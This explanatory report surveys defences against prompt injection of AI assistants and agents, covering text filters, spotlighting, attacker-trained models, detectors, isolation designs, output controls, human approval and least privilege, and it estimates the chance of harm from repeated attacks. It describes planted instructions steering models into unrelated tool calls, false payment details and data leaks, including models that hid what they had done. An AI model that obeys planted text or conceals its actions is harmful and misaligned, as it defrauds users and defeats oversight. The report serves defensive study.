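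Vendors' decisions can also affect the taxonomies. Microsoft gave the Copilot attack an identifier, which put it in the public vulnerability records, one of the two kinds of source OWASP used for its incident data. An attack that a vendor closes as "won't fix" may never appear in those records. It could still enter a database of AI harms, but only if somebody was hurt, realised an AI system was involved, and reported it.

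## Which defences break the chain

The fraud against the clerk needed four steps: the fraudster influenced the model, the model produced a false account number, the clerk trusted it, and the company paid. Defences exist for every step, but researchers have measured the ones at the model far more thoroughly than the others. This is partly because a laboratory can run thousands of attacks on a model overnight and can't do the same with clerks, so a defence with few measurements isn't necessarily weak.

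### Removing hidden text

The simplest defence at the model is to have the email or web tool pass it only the text a person would see. This would have stopped the white, zero-size instruction in the Gemini attack and the invisible repair steps on CloudSEK's web page. However, the tool has to work out how the email or page will look, which is harder than deleting a few tags, and it also removes useful invisible text, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

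This defence doesn't stop attacks that use visible text. The scammers posted their false support numbers in visible text, and Korgul and colleagues put their attacks in ordinary fields such as an event's location. None of the experiments described so far compared the same assistant with and without such a filter, so its effect on success rates is unknown.

### Telling the model which text to trust

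Developers can instead leave the untrusted text in and tell the model how to treat it. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both add little overhead, and when they were tested against a standard set of prewritten attacks, the attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time.

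*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) then tested both techniques against attackers that adapt. Software proposed an attack, measured how well it worked on the defended model, revised it and tried again, and its success rate rose above 95 percent against both techniques. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people also found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

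Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether the defences could be broken at all, so a criminal with less computing power might succeed less often. Even so, prewritten attacks alone are not an adequate test of a defence.

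Companies still use these techniques as one layer among several. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines spotlighting with detection tools and stricter controls on where information can go. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* describes a similar combination for Gemini, with the modest aim of making attacks harder, more expensive and easier to identify.

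### Training models against attackers

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore planted instructions. But a model soon learns to resist the attack patterns in its training data and stays vulnerable to others, so the difficulty is finding enough varied attacks to train on. OpenAI addresses this by training a second model to produce attacks, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe in *GPT-Red* (2026).

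In each round, the software picks a task for a defending model, such as a web search, and a goal for the attacker, such as obtaining simulated private data. The attacker can change one tool result or a few unimportant files. It tries drafts on the defending model, revises them and submits a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds without breaking the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. If completing the task weren't rewarded, the defender could resist every attack by ignoring everything it read. Training then adjusts both models, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

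OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, this way, using about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this type. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 the company's most robust model up to then, but write that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-5.6 did little better than GPT-5.5 on an outside benchmark. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 percent of the time against its most capable version and 20.8 percent against GPT-5.5, according to figures that Anthropic, a competitor, published in July 2026. The benchmark replays attacks that people wrote in Gray Swan's competitions, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist automated attacks better than attacks written by people.

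Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did much better on an updated version of the benchmark, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0 percent of the time, but these attacks were also prewritten.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) tests current models against a much more persistent attacker. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models. They then had 16 AI agents attack in eight teams of two, sharing notes and building on one another's best attempts. The agents could query the defending model up to 320 times in each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the model made one particular tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one scenario, the user wanted to book a tutoring session, and the agents had to get the model to enter blood pressure readings in a health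 tracker.

| Defending model | Scenarios resisted for 150 queries | Scenarios resisted for all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

These results come from the strongest attacking model, Gemini 4 Argon itself. It resisted weaker Gemini models for 150 queries in every scenario, so a test with only those attackers would have made it look invulnerable.

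The harmless goals may make the results look worse than dangerous ones would, because a model that follows a planted instruction to record a blood pressure reading might still refuse to delete someone's files. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model obeys the right person, separately from whether it recognises danger. They conclude that developers should probably not rely only on hardening the model.

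### Detecting attacks before the model acts

A detector is a separate safeguard that flags anything in incoming text that looks like a planted instruction. Anthropic calls its detectors probes. To test them, Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The table shows results Anthropic published in September for three models with extended thinking on.

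| Model | Successful attempts without probes | With probes | Scenarios broken without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the successful attempts but protected only two more scenarios. They would do very little against a fraudster who can try 200 times, though they would help a great deal against one who sends a single email. Anthropic calls the test conditions highly permissive, since a real attacker doesn't usually get to practise on the target's exact task and may be noticed after repeated failures.

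The probes can also be weaker in other settings. When Claude Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen, they reduced the share of attempts that succeeded only from 7.14 to 5.11 percent, according to Anthropic's July results. Any detector also raises false alarms. Office email contains many genuine instructions, and a detector that often flagged them would interrupt the work the assistant is supposed to speed up.

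### Designs that limit what planted text can do

Designers can also assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and build the rest of the system accordingly. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

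| Design | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The agent can't use what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Planted text can change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can falsify the answer about itself |
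| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads it but has no tools | Planted text can falsify the value that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, and software then runs it | Planted text can still change content that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its final reply | It protects only against instructions in the request |

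Suppose the clerk's company uses the dual-model design to prepare payments. One model reads the fraudster's email and stores the account number under a label, such as "account 1". The other model, which never sees the email, tells the payment software to use "account 1", and the software fills in the number. If the email also contained an instruction to forward the company's mailbox, the model that read it couldn't carry it out, because that model can't send anything. But the software would still enter the fraudster's account number in the payment form, just as it would have entered the real one.

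These designs are therefore much better at protecting an agent's choice of actions than the truth of what it reports. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this using the example of an agent that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change who receives the email, but it can change the schedule in it.

CaMeL, a framework by Debenedetti and colleagues, follows the code-then-execute design. Microsoft's FIDES also relies on fixed rules about where information can flow, PYMNTS reports. For example, a rule might prevent text from outside the company from ever determining who receives a file. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so a more persuasive email doesn't help the attacker.

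The designs make agents less flexible. An agent that has committed to a plan can't add a step because of something it reads, so the approach is awkward for open-ended work such as debugging software, where each error message may change what to do next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that these agents can't handle arbitrary tasks. Their ten case studies show that useful agents can follow the designs, but don't measure how many tasks an agent could no longer do.

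### Controls on the output

Software can check or restrict a model's answer before anyone receives it. OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and check its text just as carefully. Encoding the output for each receiving program stops a browser from running a planted script and barely reduces the output's usefulness. It can't stop a false account number, which contains no special characters to encode.

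OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, which lists the sites a browser may load a page's material from. This can block an image request that would carry private data to an attacker's server. It also blocks harmless images from unlisted sites, and it fails if a permitted site will pass data on, as Bing did in SearchLeak. Removing all clickable links from AI summaries would have disabled the phishing links in Permiso's Copilot tests, but users would lose genuine links too. It would not have stopped the false Gmail warning, which needed only a phone number.

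Narrow output formats limit what an attacker can make a model output. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an agent collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and writes freely, an attacker could use a malicious file to make it send them other documents. If a separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice, the attacker can at most get the malicious file included in the email, as they could by sending a real invoice. But a narrow format does not help when one of the permitted answers is what the attacker wants, as with the intruder who needed only the word "benign". A narrow format also removes any explanation that might have helped a person notice a mistake.

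Labels showing where each claim came from could restore some of the information the clerk lost when they stopped opening emails. A label beside the account number might read "external email, first message from this address". The software that retrieved the email has to attach the label, because Zenity Labs showed that a hijacked model can display the wrong reference. In a dual-model design, the software could store the source with each extracted value.

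Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that techniques for tracing data to its source may make human checks more effective, but none of the studies described here tested labels showing the source against an attacker. The HAT-Lab results give some reason for optimism, because warnings helped most where checking was easy. Even a correct label can mislead, however. The PDF with the false travel number was on a university's shared drive, so a label naming that source would have been accurate.

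### Checking through a separate channel

The clerk can stop the fraud without knowing anything about language models, by calling the supplier on a phone number from an old contract. The fraudster can't influence the supplier's answer, so a more sophisticated injection doesn't make the call less reliable. The call works equally well whether the false payment details came from a poisoned document store or from the model's own mistake.

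The clerk has to get the phone number from a source the attacker can't change, because if the clerk asks the assistant for it, the answer may come from the same planted email. Similarly, the payment program could check each account number against a supplier register that the assistant can't edit, and hold the payment if the two differ. The alert-sorting program could look up a file in the IT department's list of approved software before closing an alert, and random reviews of closed alerts would catch some of the remaining mistakes.

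Calls take time, so a company would probably reserve them for new or changed accounts and let payments to familiar accounts go through. Separate checks can also fail. The fraudster may have an accomplice at the supplier or control its phone line, and the register is only as reliable as the process for changing it. Some questions, such as which of 200 job applicants is best, have no independent source to check.

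### When a person has to approve

Many systems require a person's approval before an action takes effect. This can be a strong defence because the approver may know, for example, that the company has never paid a particular supplier abroad, or that nobody asked for certain files to be deleted. The approver can stop accidental errors as well as attacks. Approval also delays actions that are hard to undo and makes clear who is responsible for the decision.

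How well human approval works depends on what the approver can see. If they see only the hijacked model's account of its planned action, they have no independent evidence, and even a careful person may reasonably approve something harmful. The approver's decision then depends entirely on the model, even though the company appears to have two separate safeguards.

Approval is more useful when the approver sees facts that don't come from the model. For a payment, the payment system could show the recipient, the amount, the account number and the date the company last used that account. The approver also needs the time and authority to say no. Asking for approval of every trivial step slows work down and leaves people less attention for the few decisions that matter, so it makes sense to keep approval for actions that are unusual, expensive or permanent.

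### Limits on the action

The last group of defences limits the damage after a person or system has trusted a false output. OWASP recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, and checking that the person who made a request is authorised to make it. The attack on ServiceNow's agents shows why checking the person's authority isn't enough. The administrator was allowed to open the restricted ticket, but had asked only for a category. Permissions limited to the task, as well as to the person, would have stopped the agents. Cline's bot likewise didn't need shell access to sort bug reports.

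Tight permissions make an agent less useful for unexpected tasks, and somebody has to maintain them. They can also fail to prevent harm from a series of permitted actions. OWASP gives the example of an agent that retrieves sensitive data with one tool and then puts it in an answer that the wrong person can see. Kurakin and colleagues cite research on a ransomware attack made up of routine actions: listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

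Software can also check each action as the agent attempts it. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines its probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic tested it in July on 129 browser scenarios, with ten attack attempts at each. Without safeguards, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, and 81 scenarios had at least one successful attack. With auto mode, 0.08 percent of attempts succeeded, all in one scenario.

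That is the largest improvement in any of these tests, but the attackers may not have been trying to beat auto mode. According to Anthropic's September report, attackers first developed its browser attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the company then applied them to newer models. If the July test used the same method, it shows that auto mode stops attacks that weren't designed to beat it. Nasr and colleagues found that such results can collapse when attackers adapt to the defence.

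Delays and reversibility help even when every earlier defence has failed. A company could hold the first payment to any new account for two days, keep deleted files for a month, or install only software releases that are at least a week old. The last rule would have kept out the malicious release of Cline, which was available for about eight hours. But it would also delay urgent security fixes, and the payment rule would annoy new suppliers. A delay achieves nothing if nobody checks anything during it, and it can't bring back private data that has already left the company.

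### The chance that one attack succeeds

The four steps give a simple formula for the chance of harm. Let *M* mean that the attacker influences the model, *O* that a false or harmful output reaches its recipient, *T* that the recipient trusts it, and *A* that a damaging action follows and nobody reverses it in time. Then:

P(harm) = P(*M*) × P(*O* | *M*) × P(*T* | *M*, *O*) × P(*A* | *M*, *O*, *T*)

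The vertical bar means "given that". For example, P(*O* | *M*) is the chance that a false output reaches the clerk given that the fraudster has influenced the model.

This table uses invented numbers to illustrate what happens when a fraudster sends one email to the clerk's company. The second column shows the chances if the clerk rarely checks an account number, and the third shows them if the clerk nearly always phones the supplier.

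| Step, given that the earlier ones happened | Few checks | Phone checks |
|---|---|---|
| The email influences the model | 20% | 20% |
| The false number reaches the clerk | 50% | 50% |
| The clerk trusts it | 80% | 10% |
| The company pays and can't recover the money | 50% | 50% |
| **Chance of harm** | **4%** | **0.5%** |

The phone calls reduce the risk to an eighth. Reducing any other step's chance of success to an eighth of its original value would do the same, so the company can start with whichever step is cheapest to defend. If it could reduce one step's chance to zero, the attack would fail regardless of the other three.

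The formula is exact only if each probability comes from cases in which the earlier steps happened. In Gray Swan's competition, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts. In about 53 percent of those cases, its final answer also met the attackers' other requirements, which nearly always included hiding what it had done. Multiplying the two gives the 8.5 percent success rate that Dziemian and colleagues report. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action less often, and when it did, its final answer met the other requirements only about 24 percent of the time, so it was more likely to leave a visible sign.

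### Repeated attempts and shared failures

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of causing harm and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In the illustration, 25 emails would raise the risk from 4 to 64 percent with few checks, and from 0.5 to 12 percent with phone checks. The fraudster could also send one email to each of 1,000 companies with few checks and expect to defraud about 40 of them.

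Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. In the browser test without safeguards, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have broken about 98 percent of the scenarios. The attackers broke 63 percent, because some scenarios were easy to attack and others were never broken. A company can't tell from the average whether its own system is easy to attack. If it is, an attack that works once will probably work again.

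Attackers also learn, which makes later attempts more dangerous than earlier ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks through 150 queries in 87 percent of scenarios, but through all 320 in only 66 percent. In Gray Swan's competition, successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so attackers were still finding attacks that worked after thousands of failures. But the fraudster's next email is less likely to succeed if an employee has recognised and reported the last one.

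When a company combines defences, as when it runs several AI checks on one alert, it can multiply their failure rates only if the failures are independent. Anthropic argues that the two parts of auto mode fail independently because one inspects incoming data and the other inspects outgoing actions. This separation should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because an attacker can look for wording that gets past both.

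The coding results show why a company can't measure a detector on one model and assume it will do as well on another. With Claude Opus 5, adding probes cut the attack success rate from 90.93 to 18.21 percent, about a fifth of the original. The same proportional drop would have cut the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 from 19.47 to about 3.9 percent, but it fell only to 15.76 percent, four times as high. Perhaps the attacks that can deceive Sonnet 5 are also the ones that the probes tend to miss, or perhaps the probes work differently on each model.

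One safeguard can weaken another. When a classifier detects a possibly dangerous cybersecurity request, it can pass the request from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the classifier passed on about 64 percent of requests. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison is not quite fair to Opus 4.8, because the classifier decided which requests each model received. Still, more than half of all attempts on the combined system succeeded before Anthropic added the probes, while an estimate based only on Fable 5.1's own answers would have put the risk close to zero.
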